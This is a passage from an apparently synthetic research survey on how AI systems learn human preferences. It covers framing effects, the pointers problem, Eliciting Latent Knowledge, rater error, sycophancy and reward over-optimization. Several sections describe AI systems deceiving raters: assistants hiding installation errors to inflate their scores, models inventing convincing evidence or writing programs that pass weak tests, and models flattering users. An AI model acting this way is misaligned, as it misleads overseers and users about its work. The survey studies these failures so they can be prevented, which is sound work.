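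A system can also test for a bias by changing what happens to the user. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated user who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed at different rates. A user who mistakes a quarter of failures for successes will perceive success rates of 60% and 40% as 70% and 55%. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell this user from an unbiased one whose options succeed 70% and 55% of the time.

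Confirmation bias is easier to expose, because it grows with confidence. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the observer makes a favoured option fail enough times in a row, an unbiased user will very probably abandon it while a sufficiently confident biased user will keep choosing it. The test can fail when the bias has a fixed strength. Using it on real people would also mean deliberately disappointing them.

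### Comparing choices across framings

Behavioural welfare economics, which tries to judge how well off people are when their choices are inconsistent, has a more cautious method. In "Beyond Revealed Preference" (2009), Bernheim and Rangel compare choices made under conditions that differ in ways that should not affect what is good for the chooser, such as the order of a menu or the time of day. They rank one option above another only if people never choose the second when the first is available. If the office worker takes sweets at the table but orders fruit a week ahead, neither ranks above the other. If he chooses fruit over stale biscuits in both settings, fruit ranks above the biscuits.

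This gives a partial ordering, as does keeping only the judgments that survive several ways of reflecting. To rank sweets against fruit, someone has to exclude one of the settings. Bernheim and Rangel allow this when there is evidence, apart from the choices, that people misunderstood their options.

Goldin and Reck, in "Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects" (2020), study what choices under different framings show about a population's preferences. Suppose a canteen randomly assigns its customers a default snack, which they can swap. When sweets are the default, 70% end up with sweets, and when fruit is the default, 40% do. If nobody rejects a snack because it is the default, 40% would take sweets either way, 30% would take fruit either way, and 30% follow the default. If consistent choices also reflect preferences, between 40% and 70% of customers prefer sweets. Narrowing that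 range requires a further assumption about how the people who follow the default resemble the rest.

The method corrects only for influences that vary between the framings. If sweets are equally tempting under both defaults, a tempted customer will choose them consistently and count as someone who prefers them. Similarly, raters who favour agreeable replies regardless of how a developer words the question would look consistent.

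*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, it would be safer to guess that the guest wanted more.

In their model, an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2 share control of the user. After each item, there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more and a probability p that system 1 carries on regardless. Write v for the average value of an item while system 2 is interested, and let the time each item takes be worth 1 elsewhere. For users who choose to visit at all:

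Expected session length = 1/(1-q) + p/(1-p)

Expected benefit = (v-1)/(1-q) - p/(1-p)

For example, two feeds might both have v = 4, with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 in the first and q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 in the second. Swapping p and q does not change the distribution of session lengths, so users see six items on average in either feed, but the expected benefit is 14 from the first and 2 from the second. Even a platform that wanted only to make its users happy could not tell from session lengths which feed was better for them.

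If the platform then made the second feed more tempting, sessions would grow longer until p reached 6/7. Beyond that point the expected benefit would be negative and users would stop visiting. In this model system 2 decides whether to visit, so that decision carries information that session length does not. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the person's actual preferences, which the data could not show.

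*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) studies another model in which two systems act at once. In this model, choices between pairs of options cannot isolate the deliberate ranking, but adding choices among three options can. This result depends on people choosing as the model assumes. RLHF usually reduces its data to pairs, so it may discard this information.

### The inner rational agent

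Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to attempts to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that such attempts implicitly treat a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists who take this view expect to find consistent preferences once they have corrected for the errors the shell causes.

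The tempted version of the office worker has this structure, with a temptation of 2.386 added to a stable preference of -1. But someone can want sweets more when he sees them without making any mistake of fact or logic. After correcting all his mistakes, he might still want sweets at the table and fruit when he orders ahead, with no deeper preference to recover. This objection applies less to Bernheim and Rangel's method if they exclude no settings, because the method then ranks only what people choose consistently and doesn't need a hidden preference.

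*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural account, an economist can ask which preferences would make a person's attitudes coherent without supposing that a perfect reasoner is hidden inside them.

This answers the charge of bad psychology, but coherence alone does not determine which attitude should change. The office worker could become coherent by giving up sweets or by no longer minding how much sugar he eats. A record of his snacks does not show how he views that conflict, so a developer who wants to know must ask him.

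## The pointers problem and the pull toward predicting the rater

Asking people what they want is also limited, because they can answer only from what they know, but they care about much more than they know about.

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, imagines an AI system that tries to learn a person's values by showing her snapshots of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In some of these worlds, there is a genocide in a country that rarely makes the news. Nobody can take in a whole world, so she looks at a few snapshots, misses the killings, and ranks such a world the same as a similar one without genocide. Occasionally a snapshot includes a news report about mass graves, and she ranks that world low. The theory that she objects to seeing genocide on the news therefore fits her rankings better than the theory that she objects to genocide, and a system that acted on the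 better-fitting theory would keep the killings out of the news.

### Values that depend on what nobody observes

Wentworth starts from the point that people want things to be true, not merely to believe them. A woman whose friend went missing ten years ago may hope he is living happily somewhere. She may never find out, but a forged letter from him would not give her what she hopes for.

Most things people care about are latent variables, meaning quantities in their picture of the world that they infer and never directly observe. A person's eyes register light, and from it she infers trees, cars and other people's moods. A smile and a grimace can look the same in a photograph, so more photographs may not tell her who is happy. She can also value things she never thinks about, such as the happiness of a stranger on another continent.

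Wentworth makes the argument about an idealized reasoner who handles probabilities perfectly. She still acts on her estimates, so her behaviour carries no information about where they are wrong. The difficulty therefore does not come from bias or temptation.

An AI system's model of the world may predict events better than a person's and divide the world up differently, so it may not contain a variable matching what she cares about. If she values the happiness of ghosts, for example, no accurate model will contain such a variable. Her model may also lack concepts that the system uses. If the system asked her to rank descriptions of its possible actions instead of snapshots, she would have to foresee the actions' effects, and some actions might not fit into her picture of the world at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a medieval farmer's.

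The pointers problem is how to make a system's goal refer to the things people care about, when those things are latent variables in people's own world models. A system that uses a person's model inherits her false predictions, but her values may be undefined in the system's own model. Wentworth sees hope for some cases, such as trees. They form a pattern that recurs across the Earth, and examining one helps to predict others, so even an alien with a very different model would probably pick out the same pattern.

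Many things that matter in advice are less clearly defined than trees. The woman considering a move wants to feel at home in the new city. A system might predict her next year very well from how she sleeps, how often she rings her old colleagues and whether she knows her neighbours, without any variable for feeling at home. Persuading her that she feels at home would not serve her, and neither would relying on her own rough forecast.

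The system does not need to copy her concept exactly. She could ask only that, as far as she can judge, its estimates track whether she will in fact feel at home. She might come to trust those estimates more than her own, as she would trust a good doctor about whether she is ill. But its estimates have to match how she will actually feel. If a developer trains the system to match her estimates instead, it can also do that by changing her mind.

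Sometimes a concept that a person's values depend on refers to nothing. A man who has built his whole sense of duty on keeping his ancestors' ghosts content may learn that there are no ghosts. A system could predict his first reaction, but he might not trust that reaction and might want to think for a long time about what his duties now are. The right translation of his values then depends on what he would want after reflection, so a developer cannot solve the pointers problem first and leave idealized preferences for later.

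### The direct translator and the human simulator

In practice, a developer will train a system on people's answers and hope that it learns the right translation between models, rather than write that translation down. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines whether this hope is justified.

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People use the forecasts to choose actions that seem to keep the diamond safe. Some of those actions would let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast the camera's view correctly, the predictor must in some sense contain the information that the theft will happen. The team calls such information latent knowledge and wants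 to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions about it, such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

People can supply training answers only for cases where they can tell what happened. Two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The direct translator translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. The two differ when a theft is too clever for people to notice, and nobody can label those cases correctly. If people made even one mistake in the training answers, the human simulator would fit the data better because it would reproduce the mistake.

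Christiano and colleagues tried several ways of getting better data. A person who plans a trick with the camera knows what she did, so she can label cases that would fool an onlooker. But a reporter could match her labels by simulating an onlooker who checks for every trick a human might think of, and it would then miss tricks that rely on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the predictor may learn things faster than anyone can explain them. And if people adopted the predictor's model of the world, that model might not include diamonds or rooms, which brings back the pointers problem.

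The diamond is an easy case in one respect, because it is either in the room or not. The team deliberately limits itself to plain facts like this and sets aside the complexity and incoherence of human values. As with Kazeev and Phan's floor of accuracy, success would give the woman an honest account of the facts about the move but no label for how she should weigh them.

### What predictable mistakes cost

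A numerical example shows the disadvantage of serving the target. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons, each between a reply that the person would prefer on reflection and one that she would not. The raters choose the better reply in 900 of them and the worse reply in the other 100. Those 100 are also the only comparisons in which the worse reply agrees more with what the person already wanted to do.

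One system tracks considered preferences and allows for 10% of the labels being wrong, so it always gives the better reply a probability of 0.9. Under the usual loss for reward models, this gives:

Total loss = 900 × (-ln 0.9) + 100 × (-ln 0.1) = 94.8 + 230.3 ≈ 325

The average is 0.325 nats per label, or 325 nats (about 469 bits) for all 1,000 labels. Nats are the unit that natural logarithms give. A system that predicts the raters and gives each label a probability of 0.999 loses about 1 nat in total.

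Training methods tend to favour simpler patterns as well as those that fit the data. One standard way to weigh simplicity against fit is to add the length of each system's shortest program, in bits, to its loss in bits, and prefer the smaller total. The target-tracker has the smaller total only if its program is shorter by more than about 469 bits, roughly the length of a 59-character sentence stored as plain text. Real training does not measure programs in this way, so the sum illustrates the trade-off but does not predict what a given network will learn.

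The result depends on the mistakes being predictable. If the raters had pressed the wrong button on 100 random occasions, a system that predicted raters could not predict which labels were wrong. It too would do best by giving the better reply a probability of 0.9, and would lose 325 nats. Memorizing the mistakes would not help, because listing which 100 of the 1,000 labels are wrong takes about 464 bits, almost the same as the 469 bits (325 nats) it would save.

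Collecting more labels of the same kind makes the problem worse, because the number of bits saved by predicting the raters grows with every label while the programs stay the same length. With 33,000 comparisons, one for each prompt in InstructGPT's comparison data, the target-tracker's disadvantage would be about 15,500 bits.

A reward model could learn both which reply the person would prefer on reflection and that raters choose the agreeable reply whenever the two conflict. It would then predict every label. But training rewards it for giving the raters' answer, so it would push an assistant toward agreement just as a cruder reward model would. The developer would have to find the part of the model that represents the person's reflective preference and use that instead, which is the aim of work on models' internal concepts.

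### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even raters without the weakness for agreement seen in this example would make predictable mistakes if they saw only part of what an assistant did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove what RLHF does in that situation. In their model, the rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what really happened, and compares two attempts by how good she expects each to have been, but the training method assumes she saw everything.

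In one of their cases, an assistant installs software while the rater reads only the log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the log contains nothing about a package, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

An example with made-up values shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, no attempt is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth -4, and a hidden failure is worth -5 because it is harder to repair. Installations succeed half the time. When the log shows nothing, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance of no attempt, so she values an empty log at -1.

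| What the assistant does | Average true value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with normal logging | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Does not try | 0 | -1 |

RLHF would teach the assistant to hide errors. With these values, it would keep hiding them until the rater thought that at least 80% of silent logs concealed a failure. In Lang and colleagues' own simulation, the assistant stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

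They call this deceptive inflation. The assistant makes the rater overestimate its work by more than the best assistant would, and gets a higher score. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the assistant gives up real value to keep the rater from underestimating its work. For example, it might fill the log with detail the user does not want, to prove that an installation worked. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work instead of discussing what to do next.

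Their central theorem covers cases where what the rater sees follows from what happened without any randomness. If RLHF settles on behaviour that is not the best, and the best behaviour does not get the top score, then the learned behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. On average,

Score = true value + overestimation - underestimation

The learned behaviour has a higher score than the best behaviour but a lower true value, so either overestimation has gone up or underestimation has gone down. In the table, hiding errors has a true value of 0.5 and an overestimation of 2, which add up to its score of 2.5.

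A rater who knew exactly how the assistant tended to behave, and reasoned perfectly from that, would not be fooled on average, because she would know how often a log showing no errors hid a failure. Real raters don't know how often this happens, and training keeps changing the rate.

The developer might instead allow for what the rater could not see. Lang and colleagues show that this can work, but that some ambiguity may remain even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the rater's beliefs. For example, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. If the rater believes it did so in 10% of successes, and she values a success at 6, then both kinds of success might be worth 6, or an ordinary one might be worth 5 and one with errors switched off 15, since 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 is also 6. A system that inferred the second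 set of values would switch off error messages even though it had modelled her beliefs correctly.

In four small tests with a simulated rater, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour. A version given the rater's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck because the theory did not determine the answer. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. This result is encouraging, but someone still has to work out what raters believe about everything they did not see.

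The same thing can happen with advice. An assistant that searches for jobs in the new city and finds very few can leave this out of its reply, and an evening rater who reads only the reply will rate it higher for being encouraging. These theorems also assume that the rater has the right values and lacks only facts, so they do not cover the errors added by a rater whose values would change with reflection.

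### Cleaner labels

The most direct response is to make fewer labeling errors. Cutting the predictable errors in 1,000 labels from 100 to 10 reduces the target-tracker's disadvantage from 469 bits to 81. With none, both systems fit the labels equally well.

Christiano and colleagues think imperfect data is an easier problem to solve than choosing between two reporters that fit equally well. They suggest penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better, so that arbitrary choices don't count against an honest reporter. An AI critic could point out how the person might be wrong, and she could decline to judge if she was no longer sure. Developers could also look for the few labels that most affect how the reporter behaves in confusing cases and recheck them more carefully. They think a reporter that needs 10,000 examples can tolerate an error rate well below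 one in 10,000.

All this is easier with diamonds, because somebody can open the vault in a training case and look. For labels about the move, a developer can compare evening ratings with ratings made after a week of inquiry and correct the mistakes this exposes. The mistakes that remain in the data are likely to be predictable, because people who have thought carefully and still agree on something false usually share a reason for it.

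Discarding every doubtful label also has a drawback, because it leaves mainly the obvious cases, in which raters and considered preferences agree. The data then favour neither the system that predicts raters nor the one that tracks considered preferences, so which of them training produces depends on something other than the data.

### Regularization

Regularization means adding a penalty during training for some feature of a system other than its errors, such as its size. Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would be larger for the human simulator than for the translator. A penalty on complexity might do this, but only while the translator is simpler. The simulator has to contain an account of how people draw conclusions, which doesn't grow with the predictor's model. The translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, but that dictionary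 grows as the predictor's model becomes larger and stranger. For a sufficiently alien predictor, the simulator would be simpler.

They also considered penalizing a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes what the camera will show only after it has computed whether a thief will take the diamond, so an honest reporter could rely on earlier results. The exception is a thief who first tampers with the camera and then takes the diamond only if nobody will ever find out. In that case, the predictor can compute what people will believe before it computes whether the theft will happen.

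Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another strategy, which came from the centre's prize competition. It uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must answer the same way in both, so the developer rewards reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn this reward by basing its answers on a difference unrelated to the diamond.

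These counterexamples are less damaging than they may seem, because Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would succeed however the predictor works internally. They therefore rejected any proposal for which they could describe one plausible failure. A penalty that fails for an extremely alien predictor might work well for a language model that learned its concepts from human writing. In 2021 Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

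### Whether the target is the simpler concept

The most hopeful reply is that training already has an inductive bias toward the target, meaning that models tend to learn it rather than other patterns that fit about as well. Considered preferences may form a fairly simple concept, while raters' answers also reflect their tiredness, their ignorance of distant cities and their liking for compliments. The target's disadvantage of 469 bits is small compared with the information needed to describe all those influences in full.

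But a system doesn't need a full account. It can learn the target and add a rule for the exceptions, and the target-tracker then wins only if that rule is longer than 469 bits. If the 100 mistakes came from dozens of unrelated misunderstandings about tenancy law, pensions and train fares, the rule would have to list them and might well be that long. A rule such as "Raters choose the reply that agrees with the asker" is much shorter. So a system is most likely to learn mistakes that follow from a single widespread habit.

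A large language model may not have to learn either concept from scratch, because it has read a great deal about what people come to regret and what they like to hear. Christiano and colleagues note that a predictor already needs a good model of human behaviour, which a reporter could reuse to simulate people with little extra work. If a model has learned both concepts before anyone rates its replies, they differ in complexity only by how much it takes to refer to each one. We can't tell from theory which reference is shorter, but experiments that train models on deliberately flawed labels can show which concept the models end up using. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the simplest account of a person's behaviour need not be the intended one, which is another reason not to assume that simplicity favours the target.

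A developer who does rely on simplicity has a reason to prefer a few careful labels to many quick ones, as long as there are enough for the model to learn the target. If 300 labels came from people who had each spent a week on the question, and 2% of the labels had predictable mistakes, the target-tracker would be at a disadvantage of about 42 bits. Even a short rule about raters might take more bits than that to describe.

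## How well raters' answers stand in for their preferences

A rater who makes a mistake, whether random or predictable, has a preference but reports it wrongly. A rater may also have no preference between two replies and pick one because the task requires an answer.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Survey researchers have known for sixty years that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to RLHF. It starts with Converse (1964), who found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their two answers often had little to do with each other. Many seemed to have no stable opinion. An answer from someone who holds no opinion is called a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and far fewer pick a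 side when the survey offers "I don't know".

Other answers reflect real considerations but not a settled view. Slovic (1995) argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever seems relevant at the time. The same person may choose A over B and then score B higher. People also choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate.

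Ghafouri and colleagues add two more types of response. A measurement artifact comes from the rating process, for example when someone skims the reply or misreads the scale. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and when the question is reworded, fits the person's related attitudes and predicts what they do. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries talked to language models and scored the replies. In each row, one person scored the same reply more than once.

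| Type of response | Reply | Scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A greeting in response to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | A word-for-word repeat of the user's prompt | 47, 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 | 1 |

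They recommend discarding non-attitudes, asking better questions where people are constructing their answers, fixing the rating task where it causes artifacts, and training on genuine preferences.

Non-attitudes would do limited damage if they were purely random. Suppose 88% of people with an opinion prefer reply A, but 30% of raters have no opinion and pick at random. A's share falls to 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 77%, and the Bradley-Terry score gap falls from 2 to about 1.2, but the reward model still ranks A first. Constructed preferences are more troublesome, because a change of wording can push many raters toward the same reply.

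### How often raters contradict themselves

To estimate how common inconsistency is, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items rated by the same person. They matched prompts using embeddings, numerical representations of a text's meaning, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By this test, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent in PRISM, and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were.

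These percentages are hard to interpret, because similar items can deserve different scores. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical replies. In the other pairs, the rater may have liked one reply better. Of those 65, 44 also came from the same model, and the table shows these 44. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. An appendix to the paper applies the same similarity threshold to a much larger pool of PRISM pairs and finds 55% of them inconsistent.

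The PluriHarms figure is based on only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the two prompts differ in meaning. In one pair, for instance, one prompt is about how a school records grades and the other is about what personal details the school keeps. More than half of the 240 inconsistencies come from these four pairs, where a difference in scores may be reasonable. Raters scored the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points in only 31 of 392 cases.

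The other three pairs are better evidence, because the two prompts in each pair ask for the same thing in different words. Their scores differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 cases, or about one in six. In one pair, both prompts asked for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person gave the first wording 100 and the second 0, and the average scores were 79.6 and 64.7.

To sort the 44 PRISM cases into types, a coder had to judge whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. Unsurprisingly, given that criterion, the coder classed all 18 contradictions about greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes. PRISM's raters were also scoring turns in a conversation, so something other than the greeting may have affected their scores. Because the sample contains only contradictions, it can't be used to estimate what share of all ratings are non-attitudes.

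Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affects the verdict of a whole panel. This time they measured inconsistency by comparing how much a rater's scores vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary in random selections of that rater's scores. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm, on average, than the other half. Removing the less consistent half reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. In simulated panels of five, 17 verdicts changed when the panels contained only consistent raters, and 11 changed when they contained only inconsistent ones.

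This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the consistent half were closer to anybody's considered view. A rater who gives 10 to a question about treating a self-inflicted wound and 90 to a request for methods has not contradicted herself, even though her scores vary widely within a theme. Developers also cannot easily screen for inconsistency in advance, because age, politics, education and personality measures predicted almost none of it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would produce a better reward model.

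### What consistency can and cannot establish

Ratings can stand in for reflective preferences only if they are somewhat consistent. Suppose each rating is the sum of a stable part and noise that is independent each time. If ratings of the same items on two occasions correlate at r, the ratings' correlation with anything stable, including reflective preferences, is at most the square root of r. When r is 0.25, the limit is 0.5.

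A high r guarantees much less. In the two invented groups below, ratings vary for three independent reasons: how good the rater would think the reply is after reflection, how much it agrees with the rater's views, and noise.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from considered preference | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Variance from liking for agreement | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| Variance from noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
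| Correlation between two occasions | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Correlation with considered preference | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Asking everyone the same questions again would not reveal any difference between the groups. The woman who gave five stars to the advice about moving might repeat that rating every evening for a month and still change her mind after ringing some employers. A good test of consistency therefore has to keep the rater's information fixed, or it would penalize people for learning something.

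Raters can also each be consistent while answering different questions from one another. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and both will give the same answers when retested. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed what 1,500 PRISM participants had written about how an AI should behave, and found the same problem with truthfulness. About 49% asked for truthfulness, more than for any other value, but some of them wanted sourced claims, others expert opinion and others unpopular views. A single reward model trained on their comparisons would blend these standards.

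Even written answers like these involve little reflection. They averaged 40 words, and the median participant finished the survey of about twenty questions in 13 minutes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call them "top of mind" preferences.

### The preference for flattering answers

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite Sharma and colleagues (2023) as earlier evidence that people approve flawed replies when these are sycophantic. They add that Sharma and colleagues' human studies prompted the model to deceive people, which makes it harder to tell what ordinary training would produce.

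In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% higher than that of non-sycophantic ones, both in a study of hypothetical situations and in one with live conversations.

People also choose sycophantic systems after trying the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. They picked the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

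Stronger flattery does not always please people more. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports ratings of critical to extremely flattering replies about personal and work conflicts. Trust and perceived competence rose as the replies went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell when the replies became openly sycophantic. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), the ordinary version of an assistant scored highest for satisfaction, at 4.41 out of 5, ahead of two versions designed to be sycophantic and one designed to be objective, which scored 3.76.

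Some participants in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) compared an agent that always agreed with them to a "yes man", and ten complained that it offered weak arguments. Others took its agreement as confirmation that they were right, especially when its tone was neutral.

Raters' dislike of obvious flattery only partly protects against training an assistant to flatter. If raters most trust an assistant that validates them moderately, it will learn to do that, even when the person needs to hear that she is wrong. Moderate validation may be harder to notice than gushing praise.

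Not all of this preference is a mistake. After a year of reflection, the woman might still want an assistant that understands her. The objective assistant in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* also scored lowest for respect, so some participants may have objected to its manner rather than its accuracy. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could vary warmth and agreement independently, then ask people again once they knew which advice had left out something important.

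### When training makes raters' mistakes more frequent

Wen and colleagues used tasks with known correct answers to test whether RLHF leads raters to approve more wrong answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The answer key came from readers with no time limit, so the experiment compared hurried judgments with careful ones. In the programming task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run tests on it.

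The team compared each model before and after RLHF. For reading, they used one reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks raters had made in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
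|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed after RLHF. The raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after it, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so they had not become lazier. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the raters' tests but failed harder ones. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers fooled people far less often.

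A later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how far this applies to ordinary RLHF. It found that the reward models in the reading task never saw the passage. The model being trained saw only shortened passages, and 86–88% of them lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model could therefore learn to sound right but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

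Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using the full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but withheld the full passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human raters, nor did they retrain the programming model, for which they found less severe truncation. Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because hurried raters can't check a long document either.

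The original experiment is still evidence that RLHF can lead people to make more mistakes when the reward cannot distinguish true answers from plausible ones, as one would expect from the theorems on partial observation. It is poor evidence of how often this happens when developers supply the relevant information. But no document they could supply would include what the woman would think of the move after reflection.

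### Over-optimization

To find the point where optimizing a proxy starts to make the true result worse, researchers need to measure that result accurately at many stages of optimization. The differences between stages can be small, so each measurement takes many human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, considered this too expensive and replaced the humans with a reward model.

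"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treated the scores of InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, as the ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized a language model's output against each proxy. They could use the gold model to measure the quality of the replies at any point.

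They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n replies and the proxy picks its favourite. Gao and colleagues measured how far either method had moved the output from the starting model with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Writing d for its square root, they fitted these curves to the gold score:

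Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α - βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α - β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how quickly the gains shrink. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, choosing the reply with the highest proxy score from about 6 gives d = 1 and a gold score of about 0.75. Choosing from about 147 gives d = 2 and the maximum gold score, 1. Choosing from about 22,000 gives d = 3, and the gold score falls back to 0.75, although the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to data for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

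Random error alone cannot explain the decline. Suppose a proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then the true score rises on average by half as much as the proxy, and never falls as the proxy rises. Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the decline is that optimization produces replies unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

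Larger proxies and more data both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, the proxies did little better than chance. So 300 labels that each took a week of thought may be too few to train a reward model, although today's much larger models may need fewer comparisons. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, like the one in InstructGPT, had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites work that found the same rise and fall when developers trained a language model directly on preferences.

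The gold model is a model of contractors' quick judgments. Gao and colleagues therefore measured how far a reward model differs from its labels, and they state that their design does not measure how far the labels differ from what people want. If the contractors liked flattery, the gold model would probably reward it too, and the replies at the top of the curve would be flattering.

Collecting fresh labels during training and refitting the reward model should delay the decline, according to their equations. If the same raters supply those labels, this corrects the reward model's errors about the raters but not the raters' own errors. A developer can also use fresh ratings to see when approval has peaked. But the replies may have started getting worse by the woman's considered standard long before that, and the developer would have no gold model to check them against.

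## What happens to preferences when people do reflect

People can do some kinds of reflection in minutes or days, so researchers can record what they want before and after. A recorded change of mind is a label that a panel of raters cannot supply, but its value depends on what caused the change. A woman deciding whether to move might change her mind because she learned something about the job market, because her interviewer hinted at an answer, or because everyone else in the room disagreed with her.

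### A weekend of deliberation

A deliberative poll asks a random sample of the public the same questions about an issue before and after giving them balanced information and time to discuss it. The aim is to find out what the public as a whole would think if it could consider the issue properly.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 policy proposals in five areas. They discussed each area in moderated groups of about 13, then questioned experts who disagreed with one another. Before and after the weekend, they rated every proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 people answered the same questions over about the same period but did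 not deliberate.

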